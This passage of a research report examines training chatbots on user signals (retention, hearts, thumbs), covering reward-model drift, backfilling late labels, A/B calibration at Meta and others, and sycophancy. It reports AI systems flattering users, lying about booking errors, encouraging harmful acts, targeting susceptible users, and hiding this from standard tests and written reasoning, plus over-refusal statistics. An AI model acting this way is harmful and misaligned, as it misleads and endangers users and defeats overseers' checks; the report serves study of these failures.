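Reinforcement learning fits a chatbot more closely, because the policy is what users see. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the policy can change both the rewards and how one situation leads to another. Repeated training converges to a stable policy if both change smoothly and the objective includes a suitable penalty. However, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such methods aim for stable policies, which are generally not the best ones. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proves that simple retraining can also be suboptimal for prediction, even when the model changes the data in simple ways.

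The theorem's conditions guarantee convergence, though a loop may still settle without them. But when a model's influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist, or finding it may take too much computation to be practical. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore studies mixtures, in which a company picks at random from several models. A mixture can be stable on average even if none of its models is stable alone.

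Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong feedback. The paper assumes that the average outcome for an item is a·q + b·f, where q is a property of the item that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and f is the current model's prediction. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two influences. If training includes a penalty δ on large predictions, each round gives:

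next f = (a · q + b · f) / (1 + δ)

If 0 < b < 1 + δ, the predictions approach a fixed multiple of q and so rank items by quality, even if the model's own influence on the outcome is much larger. A company can ensure this by choosing a large enough δ or by rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after every round. A version of the result covers binary cross-entropy, the loss Han and colleagues used for P[Love].

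In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on its quality. Without a penalty, each round of retraining removes 10% of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the original error. At Meta's pace of about one new version of its characters a month, 22 rounds would take nearly two years.

This result is hard to apply to chatbots mainly because q is whatever influences the outcome independently of the model's predictions, which need not be quality. If people are naturally curious about teasers, that curiosity is part of q, and retraining on continuation will converge on replies that exploit it. Hardt's result may help with self-fulfilling predictions, but it doesn't correct a signal that measures the wrong thing.

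The ranking can also go wrong when feedback is stronger for some replies than for others. Suppose a calm reply has a·q = 0.3 and no feedback (b = 0), while a dramatic one has a·q = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Without a penalty, the calm reply's score settles at 0.3 and the dramatic one's at 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The dramatic reply ranks higher even though its a·q, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, is smaller. Hardt acknowledges that unequal feedback can have this effect.

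The result also holds only if every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. If Meta's heart-trained policies, which already asked fewer follow-up questions, had stopped asking them altogether, no one could have learned from new logs that users missed them.

### Evidence from successive versions

No public study appears to have tracked how often satisfied and dissatisfied users continue conversations, copy replies or send hearts across successive versions of a company's chatbot. The nearest evidence from a large product concerns annotators' labels. Nie and colleagues trained four preference models between September and December 2024, each on all the comparisons collected by then, and tested them on the batches from each period. Annotators produced static data by reading a finished conversation and comparing possible last replies, and interactive data by talking to the character and comparing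 its replies after each turn.

| Model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

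*Accuracy on static / interactive comparisons. Guessing would give 50%.*

The September model's accuracy on static data fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 56–58% on later batches. On later interactive data, it was hardly better than guessing. In Meta's separate experiment on annotator agreement, a model scored 59% on single verdicts before any training on those data. The two tests used different comparisons, but the similar scores suggest that little of what the September model had learned was useful a month later.

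A change in annotators' preferences probably did not cause this. A steady drift should have made the September model less accurate with each batch, but its accuracy fell at once and then stayed about level. The December model also did at least as well on the September batch as the September model had. If annotators had reversed their verdicts on similar replies, one model could hardly fit every batch so well unless it had learned to recognise the period and apply different standards. Nie and colleagues attribute the annotators' consistency to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant.

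The table therefore shows how quickly a reward model can lose accuracy when the conversations and replies change. It cannot show signal drift, because the labels come from annotators who follow fixed guidelines, not from users whose habits depend on the product.

Meta's user-signal models provide weaker evidence of signal drift. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that the models' scores for continuation and thumbs-up tended to rise from version 7 to version 12, yet version 12 reduced engagement depth in its live test. Signal drift could explain the mismatch, but so could replies unlike those the models were trained on, or an error in the models that the policy had learned to exploit.

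Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether a signal keeps its meaning, and found no drift. In each of six rounds, they collected the messages workers sent during the game, had the same language model classify each as positive or negative feedback, and trained the game-playing model on the actions that received positive feedback. Other workers read samples from every round and judged whether the speaker had been satisfied. In every round, they rated more than 90% of the messages classified as positive as either positive or neutral.

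The researchers also brought back the original game-playing model in the last round. It succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 31% at the start, so the workers' adaptation explains little of the trained model's improvement. The trained model also kept improving over the six rounds, apart from a plateau in the fourth and fifth. This improvement would be unlikely if the feedback had stopped reflecting success.

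However, the workers who checked the classifier inferred satisfaction from the same messages it used. They could confirm that it correctly labeled "great" as praise, but not that the person who wrote it was satisfied. The share of positive labels that are correct is also easier to keep high as a model improves, because more of its actions deserve praise.

The most important difference from a chatbot is that the model in the game could only select or deselect shapes. It could not flatter the workers, tease them or make them feel guilty about leaving. The experiment is good evidence that people can change how they talk to a model without making their feedback useless for training. It does not test what happens when the model's own writing can provoke that feedback.

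## Backfill: correcting the reward model with late outcomes and experiment results

The reward model needs correcting when users start reacting differently or the policy starts writing new kinds of replies. Backfill, the step that Kaon AI leaves unexplained in its loop, is meant to make these corrections. The term covers two operations. One fills in outcomes that were still unknown when the company last trained the reward model. The other compares the reward model's predictions with A/B test results and adjusts the predictions.

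### Filling in late outcomes

If the database stores a 0 while a label's window is still open, some of those zeros will become positive when the user returns. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls these fake negatives. A company can avoid training on them in five steps.

1. When the app shows a reply, the logging system opens a label for each time window.
2. When the outcome occurs or the window closes, the system adds the final value and the date on which it became known. It keeps the earlier entry.
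3. Before training, engineers choose a cutoff date. They use only what the log contained on that date, and only replies old enough for their windows to have closed.
4. They train the reward model and store the cutoff date, label definitions, filters and sampling weights with it.
5. They test the model on conversations from after the cutoff, once those windows have closed too.

Keeping the earlier entries allows a fair comparison later. Suppose the app sends a reply on 1 June and the user returns on 6 June. A model trained on 4 June could not have used that return. If the system overwrites the label and engineers later repeat the 4 June training to compare two methods, both methods will look better than they would have been in use. Storing definitions also helps keep comparisons fair, because if the company changes "returned" from opening the app to sending a message, the return rate will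 fall even if nobody behaves differently.

A company that cannot wait for the window to close can treat early and late evidence separately. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for advertising on the video app Kwai, where a purchase can follow a click by up to 30 days. By default, each click enters the training data after one hour, labeled by whether the user has bought anything yet. Later purchases update only a small model of how long people take to buy. The main model is trained so that its 30-day prediction, multiplied by the share of purchases the small model predicts within an hour, matches the one-hour label. When late purchases also updated the main model, its predictions became less accurate.

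Late outcomes also need a correction for changes in traffic. Suppose that on a normal day, 100 users return to an app after one day away and another 100 return after six. If the app had three times its usual traffic yesterday, today's log will show 300 one-day returns and 100 six-day returns. Users will seem to be returning sooner, although only the traffic has changed. Kwai's system corrects for this by accounting for how many purchases it predicted from the clicks of each earlier period.

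Kwai tested the system on 10% of its traffic for eight days, then waited until every user's 30-day window had closed before calculating the results. Purchases and other target actions rose by 2.1%, and the ratio of predicted to observed actions moved from 0.961 to 0.990. The system stores the target window, the definition of a purchase and the delay model's settings as a single version.

Filled-in outcomes can leak into the evaluation. If a training row includes the total number of turns in the session, the reward model can use that number to infer that the user continued. Its inputs should contain only information that existed when the app sent the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use timestamps to screen the extra information they add to old logs. They also evaluate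 new policies with a separate scoring model on logs they held back from training. For a chatbot, engineers should keep each user's conversations entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Otherwise, the model could identify a user in the test data whose return was already in the training data.

### Correcting predictions with A/B results

An A/B test shows whether a higher reward score led to the expected change in behaviour. To learn from it, a company has to record its prediction in advance.

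1. Before the test, engineers score the current policy and the candidate on the same fixed prompts, using a reward model they no longer change. They store the difference in average score and the lift they expect from it.
2. They run the test and wait for the outcome window to close.
3. They store the measured lift and its margin of error beside the prediction, even if the company rejects the candidate.
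4. They refit the relationship between score differences and lifts on all completed tests, and use it to predict the next one.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses the same kind of record to choose early metrics for future tests.

Here is an invented example with four past experiments.

| Experiment | Difference in average score | Lift in D7 retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
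| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6% |

If no difference in score should mean no lift, the best-fitting line goes through zero. Its slope is the sum of each score difference times its lift, divided by the sum of the squared score differences:

slope = 1.20 / 0.30 = 4.0

A fifth candidate scores 0.5 above the current policy, so the predicted lift is 2.0%, with a 95% prediction interval from 1.4% to 2.6%. The live test measures a lift of only 0.5%. Adding this result lowers the slope to 1.45/0.55 = 2.6. For a sixth candidate with a score difference of 0.3, the forecast falls from 1.2% to 0.8%, and its interval widens from 0.7%–1.7% to −0.9%–2.5%.

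A single line may be the wrong model, though. Suppose the fifth policy was the first one trained directly against the reward model. The engineers could keep the slope of 4.0 for other policies and start a second line, with a slope of 1.0, for policies trained this way. One experiment can't show which explanation is right.

The new slope also does not improve training. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the policy would learn the same thing as before. To improve training, engineers have to find the replies that the reward model scored too highly. They could compare predicted and measured lifts for each type of conversation, then retrain the reward model on new labels from the types with the largest errors. This takes a lot of traffic because smaller groups have larger margins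 of error.

After a test, the company has both a forecast and a measured lift, and may have to choose between them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies a similar choice at Netflix, between an early metric and the metric the company cares about:

decision score = a · (effect on early metric) + (1 − a) · (effect on target metric)

Past experiments determine the weight a. It is larger when the early metric has predicted the target well, and it shrinks towards zero as the test gets larger, because a large enough test measures the target accurately on its own. A reward-model forecast should likewise get less weight after a large test than after a small one.

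If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the test group of a live test, their first-day activity and later retention will both be higher, so the early metric will seem to predict the late one even if the policies are identical. Scores on fixed prompts avoid this problem. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) measured the effect in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. The payoff from a decision looked more than twice as large when it was measured on the same customers whose data informed the decision (0.562) as when it was measured on different customers (0.249).

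Estimating the shared error and subtracting it, the usual remedy, can make the ranking of early metrics less accurate. In simulations based on Zalando's experiments, the uncorrected method put 81.7% of pairs of early metrics in the right order, compared with 64.3% for the most aggressive correction. Metrics that track the target tend to share more error with it, so subtracting that error makes good and bad metrics harder to tell apart.

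### Two conflicting reports on offline scores

Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between P[Love] scores and live hearts, but across only ten versions of the chatbot. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship was strong even allowing for chance. They conclude that they can tell in advance whether "an arbitrary new LLM" will improve the user experience, as measured by hearts.

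This goes too far, because none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the score. They may have differed in ordinary ways, such as how warm they sounded, that affected both P[Love] and real users. Training against P[Love] favours anything that raises the score, including replies that the ten versions rarely wrote, and the correlation is weak evidence of how users will react to those replies.

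The policies later trained on hearts are a small test of this. The policy with the highest score still received the most hearts, but the size of the effect was less predictable. The smaller weight on P[Love] raised the average score by 0.0039 and hearts by 9.7%. The larger weight raised the score by 0.0072, which at the same rate would have increased hearts by 18%, but the live test found 28%. The 9.7% estimate is so uncertain (0.7% to 18.7%) that the rate could still have been the same for both weights.

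Predicting hearts was also not enough to identify the better chatbot. The highest-scoring policy answered gibberish with farewells, and a company choosing by score alone would have released it. Han and colleagues recommend using P[Love] alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

Kaon AI had much less success with offline scores. It ranked models by the quality of single replies and compared the ranking with retention, return rates, conversation depth and reading time. The correlation was unstable, and the model that ranked first offline often finished in the middle or lower half of the live ranking. Kaon doesn't report the correlations or the number of models.

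The two reports are compatible because P[Love] predicted the same quick reaction it was trained on, while Kaon used judgements of single replies to predict what people did hours or days later.

### Meta's frozen test

The study by Li and colleagues at Meta is the most detailed public test of whether offline scores predict live results. It covers 489 comparisons between a candidate and its control, from 27 experiments on a chatbot that can use tools.

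They divide the problem into three alignments, which engineers should check in order because a later step cannot repair an earlier one:

- The training label has to represent what the company wants. Here a return within six hours has to stand for engagement over seven days.
- The classifier trained on that label has to respond to real differences between candidates, including behaviour that is missing from the logs.
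- The test conversations and the way engineers combine the scores have to preserve the differences that appear in live tests.

The study tests only the whole chain, so it doesn't show whether the first two alignments hold.

Each candidate answers 4,832 fixed prompts from old conversations, and the classifier scores the answers. A calibration map then predicts the live effect by taking a weighted sum of four quantities available before the test and multiplying it by a factor for the test's length. The quantities include the difference in classifier score between the candidate and the control, and a tier term, which records whether the candidate's capability tier is higher than, lower than or the same as the control's. Li and colleagues chose the map from 32 versions using past experiments, then froze it.

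The main test used 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. A prediction counted as a call if its interval excluded zero, and a call was correct if the live effect was statistically significant in the same direction. The map made 75 calls, of which 58 were correct. The live tests found 68 significant effects, so it missed ten. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 · 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%

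| Comparisons | F1, classifier alone | F1, calibration map | Calls in the wrong direction, classifier alone | Calls in the wrong direction, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |
| 35 between different tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| 78 within the same tier | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. In the experiments before the freeze, the classifier alone got 57 of its 64 predictions on these comparisons right. In the two batches of experiments after the freeze, it got 53 of 54 wrong. The first of these batches contained candidates with unusually high classifier scores, and the classifier had also been wrong about most of the few earlier candidates that scored this high. A score can therefore predict live results well for one set of candidates and fail on the next, even when nobody has trained a policy against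 it.

The tier term corrected the direction. In the first batch after the freeze, removing it brought back all 22 errors. The tier term without the classifier reached an F1 of 97.8% in that batch, compared with 77.2% for the full map, but it used the full map's intervals. With intervals based only on its own past errors, it would have made no calls. The classifier was more useful in an earlier set of 84 comparisons, where F1 was 48.2% with the tier term alone, 63.9% with the classifier alone, 77.7% with both and 87.3% with the full map.

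Within a tier, the map's advantage over the classifier was only 3.7 points, and resampling whole experiments gave a range from 0 to 11.1 points. This is the weakest result for Meta's purposes, because the company uses the map to decide which training checkpoints and system prompts to test, and most of those comparisons are within a tier. The map's performance also varied between experiments, with an F1 of 51.6% in the largest one.

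The classifier still did better than the alternatives. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, a calibrated version reached 72.4%, while the best of five other offline evaluators at Meta reached 46.7%. The live test results also changed little between day three and day seven. No effect that was significant at both points changed direction, and the verdict (positive, negative or unclear) was the same in 87.8% of 286 comparisons. These comparisons did not measure effects over months.

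Letting the conversation continue may improve the predictions. With a limit of 1,000 classifier scores, scoring 1,000 prompts once gave an F1 of 68.2%, while following 250 conversations through three simulated user turns gave 79.8%. But Li and colleagues chose the best setting on the same data, and in a broader comparison the gain was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

They made every prediction before its experiment began, but decided how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after seeing them. They also had results only for candidates that Meta had chosen to test. They therefore recommend using the map to decide what to test first, and still using live experiments and human review to decide what to release.

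### Repairs for signal drift

A/B tests can show when a new policy has changed what a signal predicts. Suppose 30% of control users who pass ten turns return the next week, but only 22% of those under the new policy do. Because the company assigned users at random, a difference too large for chance must come from the new policy. Engineers can then count a long conversation under that policy as 0.22 of a return instead of 0.30. This keeps the signal tied to retention, though retention may be a poor measure of satisfaction.

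Another repair reweights old data to resemble the current policy's replies. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss for each old pair of replies by:

w = [π_new(A) · π_new(B)] / [π_old(A) · π_old(B)]

Here π_new(A) is the probability that the current policy produces reply A, and π_old(A) is the probability under the policy that produced the data. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce get more weight. The company has to log π_old(A) for every reply or keep the old model to compute it.

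The weights can become extreme. If the new policy makes each word of a 100-word reply 5% more likely, the reply's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 131 into 1.005 and keeps their corrected data very close to the original data.

The method still improved results in a summarisation task judged by a larger reward model. Summaries were preferred to the reference summaries in 59.6% of comparisons after ordinary training and 71.7% after the full method. But the full method also updates the reference model used to limit how far the policy can move. Updating the reference model alone raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain.

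Limiting the weights more directly, by capping them, can bias the estimate. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) used weights to predict the result of a live test at the advertising company Criteo. Detecting a 1% improvement required a cap below 100 to keep random error small enough, but a cap above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias, so no cap met both requirements. The bias is small only if the new policy does badly on the choices it makes more often than the old one, whereas its developers hope it does well on them.

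Even perfect weights would not correct signal drift. The method assumes that preferences stay the same, so the probability that people prefer A to B appears in both the numerator and denominator in the derivation and cancels out. Reweighting can correct for the policy writing more teasers, but not for users getting tired of them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model to the latest policy's replies during training. It reports faster training, but its method also starts from the old preference data.

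Drift in satisfaction is easier to detect with ratings from people. A company can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of conversations and replies that people have rated, and score it with every new reward model. If the average score rises from 1.0 to 1.6, the scale has moved, and engineers can subtract 0.6 before comparing versions. If the new model's rankings agree less with the human ratings than the previous model's did, it has probably become worse at judging the replies.

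A fixed set can't show how users react to the latest policy, so the company also needs fresh ratings from a random sample of current users. In the earlier invented example of teasers, surveys of 400 users who continued under each policy would easily detect that the satisfied share had fallen from 79% to 64%. Under the new policy, 66% of users continued. If the company also surveyed those who left and found that 53% were satisfied, it could correct its estimate:

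0.66 × 64% + 0.34 × 53% ≈ 60%

The old shares would have given 69%. The correction works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

How often to retrain the reward model depends partly on how fast the labels arrive. Monthly releases like Meta's leave time for a seven-day test and a seven-day label, while a company that updates its policy daily has to retrain on quick signals and correct them later with retention data. Retraining more often isn't always better. Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training samples, and the longest interval worked best. They suspect that part of the training algorithm needs time to adjust to each new reward model.

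### What backfill cannot fix

Even hundreds of experiments may provide little information. According to Provenzano, a few of Zalando's 262 experiments dominated the results, so for the typical early metric the full set carried about as much information as ten equally informative experiments. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the long-term metric reflected real differences between experiments, and the rest was sampling error.

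Li and colleagues repeatedly fitted simpler maps on past experiments and used them to predict the next one. All 14 predictions in the wrong direction came from maps fitted on only four or six experiments. There were none with seven or more, although the maps still missed many effects. A start-up that has run five live tests should therefore put little trust in the slope fitted to them.

Recording only the released candidates makes the record misleading as well as short. Suppose many candidates each have a true lift of 1%, the standard error is also 1%, and the company releases those with a measured lift above 1.96%. The released candidates will have an average measured lift of about 2.5%, so a map fitted only to them would predict effects about two and a half times their true size. Chou also notes that tests with too few users lead companies to overstate the value of winning changes. Recording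 the failures corrects this bias, but the company still learns nothing about candidates that the reward model rejected before any live test. To find out whether the model rejects good candidates, the company would have to test a few low-scoring ones too.

Backfill also assumes that the target metric is a good one. Li and colleagues point out that a user may return within six hours because the chatbot was useful or because it was not. If a new policy gives incomplete answers and more users return to ask again, the late labels will be accurate and the A/B test will correctly show more returns. Backfill would then train the reward model to score incomplete answers higher.

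## Flattery, manipulation and dependence in loops driven by user signals

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poor business plan is brilliant. The user gives the reply a thumbs-up and returns the next day. The log records both actions correctly and a good reward model predicts them, but the user is now more confident in a bad plan. User signals record approval or use, not benefit, so a company can calibrate its reward model perfectly and still train the chatbot to serve people badly. Researchers call such flattery sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with users against the evidence.

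### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised everything. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

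OpenAI published two explanations within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is longer and describes the training. OpenAI uses a weighted combination of rewards, for example for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the chatbot's memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

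Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering reply 0.3 points higher. Adding either new reward alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.1, but adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

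Before its release, the update did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that users in the test were also more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model seemed off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but they agree that OpenAI released the model because of the favourable metrics and had no sycophancy test in its release process.

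OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But if the reporting on daily returns is right, a somewhat longer window would have favoured the same model. Waiting helps when it gives users time to discover that a reply was wrong, as the buyers did in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. Someone who enjoys unearned praise may take months to realise it was unearned, or may never realise it.

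The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the current version, so flattery that grows over several updates can look like a small change each time. Scoring a fixed set of test conversations for sycophancy at every release would show the total increase.

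OpenAI said it would add such evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some models on volunteers first.

### Where flattery enters training

The update fits a common view that training on people's preferences makes models sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism in which flaws in human feedback lead a model to put agreement before factual correctness. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues find in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that most of the sycophancy is already present before preference training.

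One study tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour the better of two replies (preference training). The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinion, or was too accommodating in personal advice.

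| Sycophancy before → after preference training | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Accommodates the user in personal advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four cases were in OLMo 3. The average change across all nine cases was close to zero.

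These results don't rule out the thumbs data as a cause of the sycophancy at OpenAI. The open models learned from prepared datasets of preferred and rejected replies, not from the reactions of a product's users, and OpenAI was updating a model that had already gone through every training stage. But the results suggest that a company would still have a sycophantic chatbot if it only removed user signals from training. To tell how much flattery the loop adds, the company has to measure flattery in the policy before the loop starts.

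### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a policy might learn if a company trained it directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used language models to simulate the users because an experiment on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked to the simulated users, who approved or disapproved of the conversation. KTO, an algorithm that needs only single replies marked good or bad, then trained the model towards the approved conversations and away from the others.

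| Setting | What the simulated users approved of | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a booking error they couldn't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
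| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and seldom behaved this way at first, except in some of the conversations about risky choices. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

It is unrealistic to assume that every user in therapy wants encouragement to do harm, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

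A simple example shows why training leads to harmful advice targeted at susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful advice, while the other 98% approve only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 98% approval and giving everyone harmful advice earns 2%, but giving each group the advice it approves of earns 100%. In an A/B test, the targeted policy would look slightly better than good advice for everyone.

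We can't tell from the simulation how many such people exist, because the researchers wrote the users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, they found that risky conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average.

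Approval also depended on whether users noticed the harm, so a thumbs-down can reveal harm only to the extent that the user recognises it. Approval was above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written. This was probably because many of these users expressed regret.

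The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, but who gives ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic errors, people have less reason to complain, so emotional conversations may make up a larger share of the ratings. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would then give those conversations more influence without deciding to.

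The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings. Their study shows that real users sometimes approve of risky conversations, and the simulation shows what can happen when a model is trained on such approval. No public experiment appears to have tested both the approval and the effect of training on it with real users.

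### Safeguards and their measured effects

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the manipulation by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of deleting them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged the user from travelling,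 which the filter often missed.

Standard tests did not reliably detect the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they did not change at all. Mixing in safety examples improved the scores while the harmful therapy advice continued, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked. The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal the problem either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A company would do better to test for manipulation in the kinds of conversation it trains on, and to look separately at users who seem dependent or easily led.

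Another possible safeguard is a reward model trained on broader judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce replies that weaken the user's own judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The share of such replies changed little when the reward model had more to choose from. On these artificial prompts, it showed little preference for or against them, whereas users appeared to prefer them.

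OpenAI's later models show that a company can reduce the problem, but they don't show which change reduces it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusions more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

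Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The safeguard had apparently made the product safer but worsened its engagement metrics, so a loop that optimises those metrics would tend to undo the safeguard.

### Engagement as a measure of benefit

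Nie and colleagues at Meta define their goal as raising the breadth and depth of engagement. Their characters are meant for entertainment and company, and conversations with them have no correct answer to check, so it is reasonable to treat people's choice to keep talking as evidence that they like the product. Han and colleagues are more cautious about their own signal and describe hearts as "practical proxies", not direct measurements of satisfaction.

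Both teams also train on other rewards to limit the influence of these signals, although training on hearts still made Meta AI somewhat less helpful. Nie and colleagues deploy a new version only after it passes automated safety checks and withstands testers' attempts to provoke unsafe replies.

There is some evidence that this works. Over 15 versions of Meta's characters, unnecessary refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, and the share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. But all three measures would also improve if the characters became more flattering. The response metrics that Nie and colleagues list include emojis, formatting and refusals, but not agreement with false claims or users' dependence.

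Using such signals to approve releases could also stop a company from correcting a sycophantic chatbot. Han and colleagues suggest that Meta could block any model that P[Love] predicts will receive fewer hearts, provided it also runs other checks. A model that flatters less might well receive fewer hearts, so this rule could block its release.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to retention targets because they reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the chatbot less. They argue that companies should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, which would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule its objections.

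OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that returning users show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people also return to things they depend on. A joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes. The researchers caution that this is a correlation. Heavy use may not cause the worse outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more, but a company still can't treat heavy use as proof that people are doing well.

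Attachment to a model is just as ambiguous. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026). Some of them protested. These users may have stayed because the model helped them in ways its successors did not, or because they had come to rely on its approval. Their usage logs would look much the same either way.

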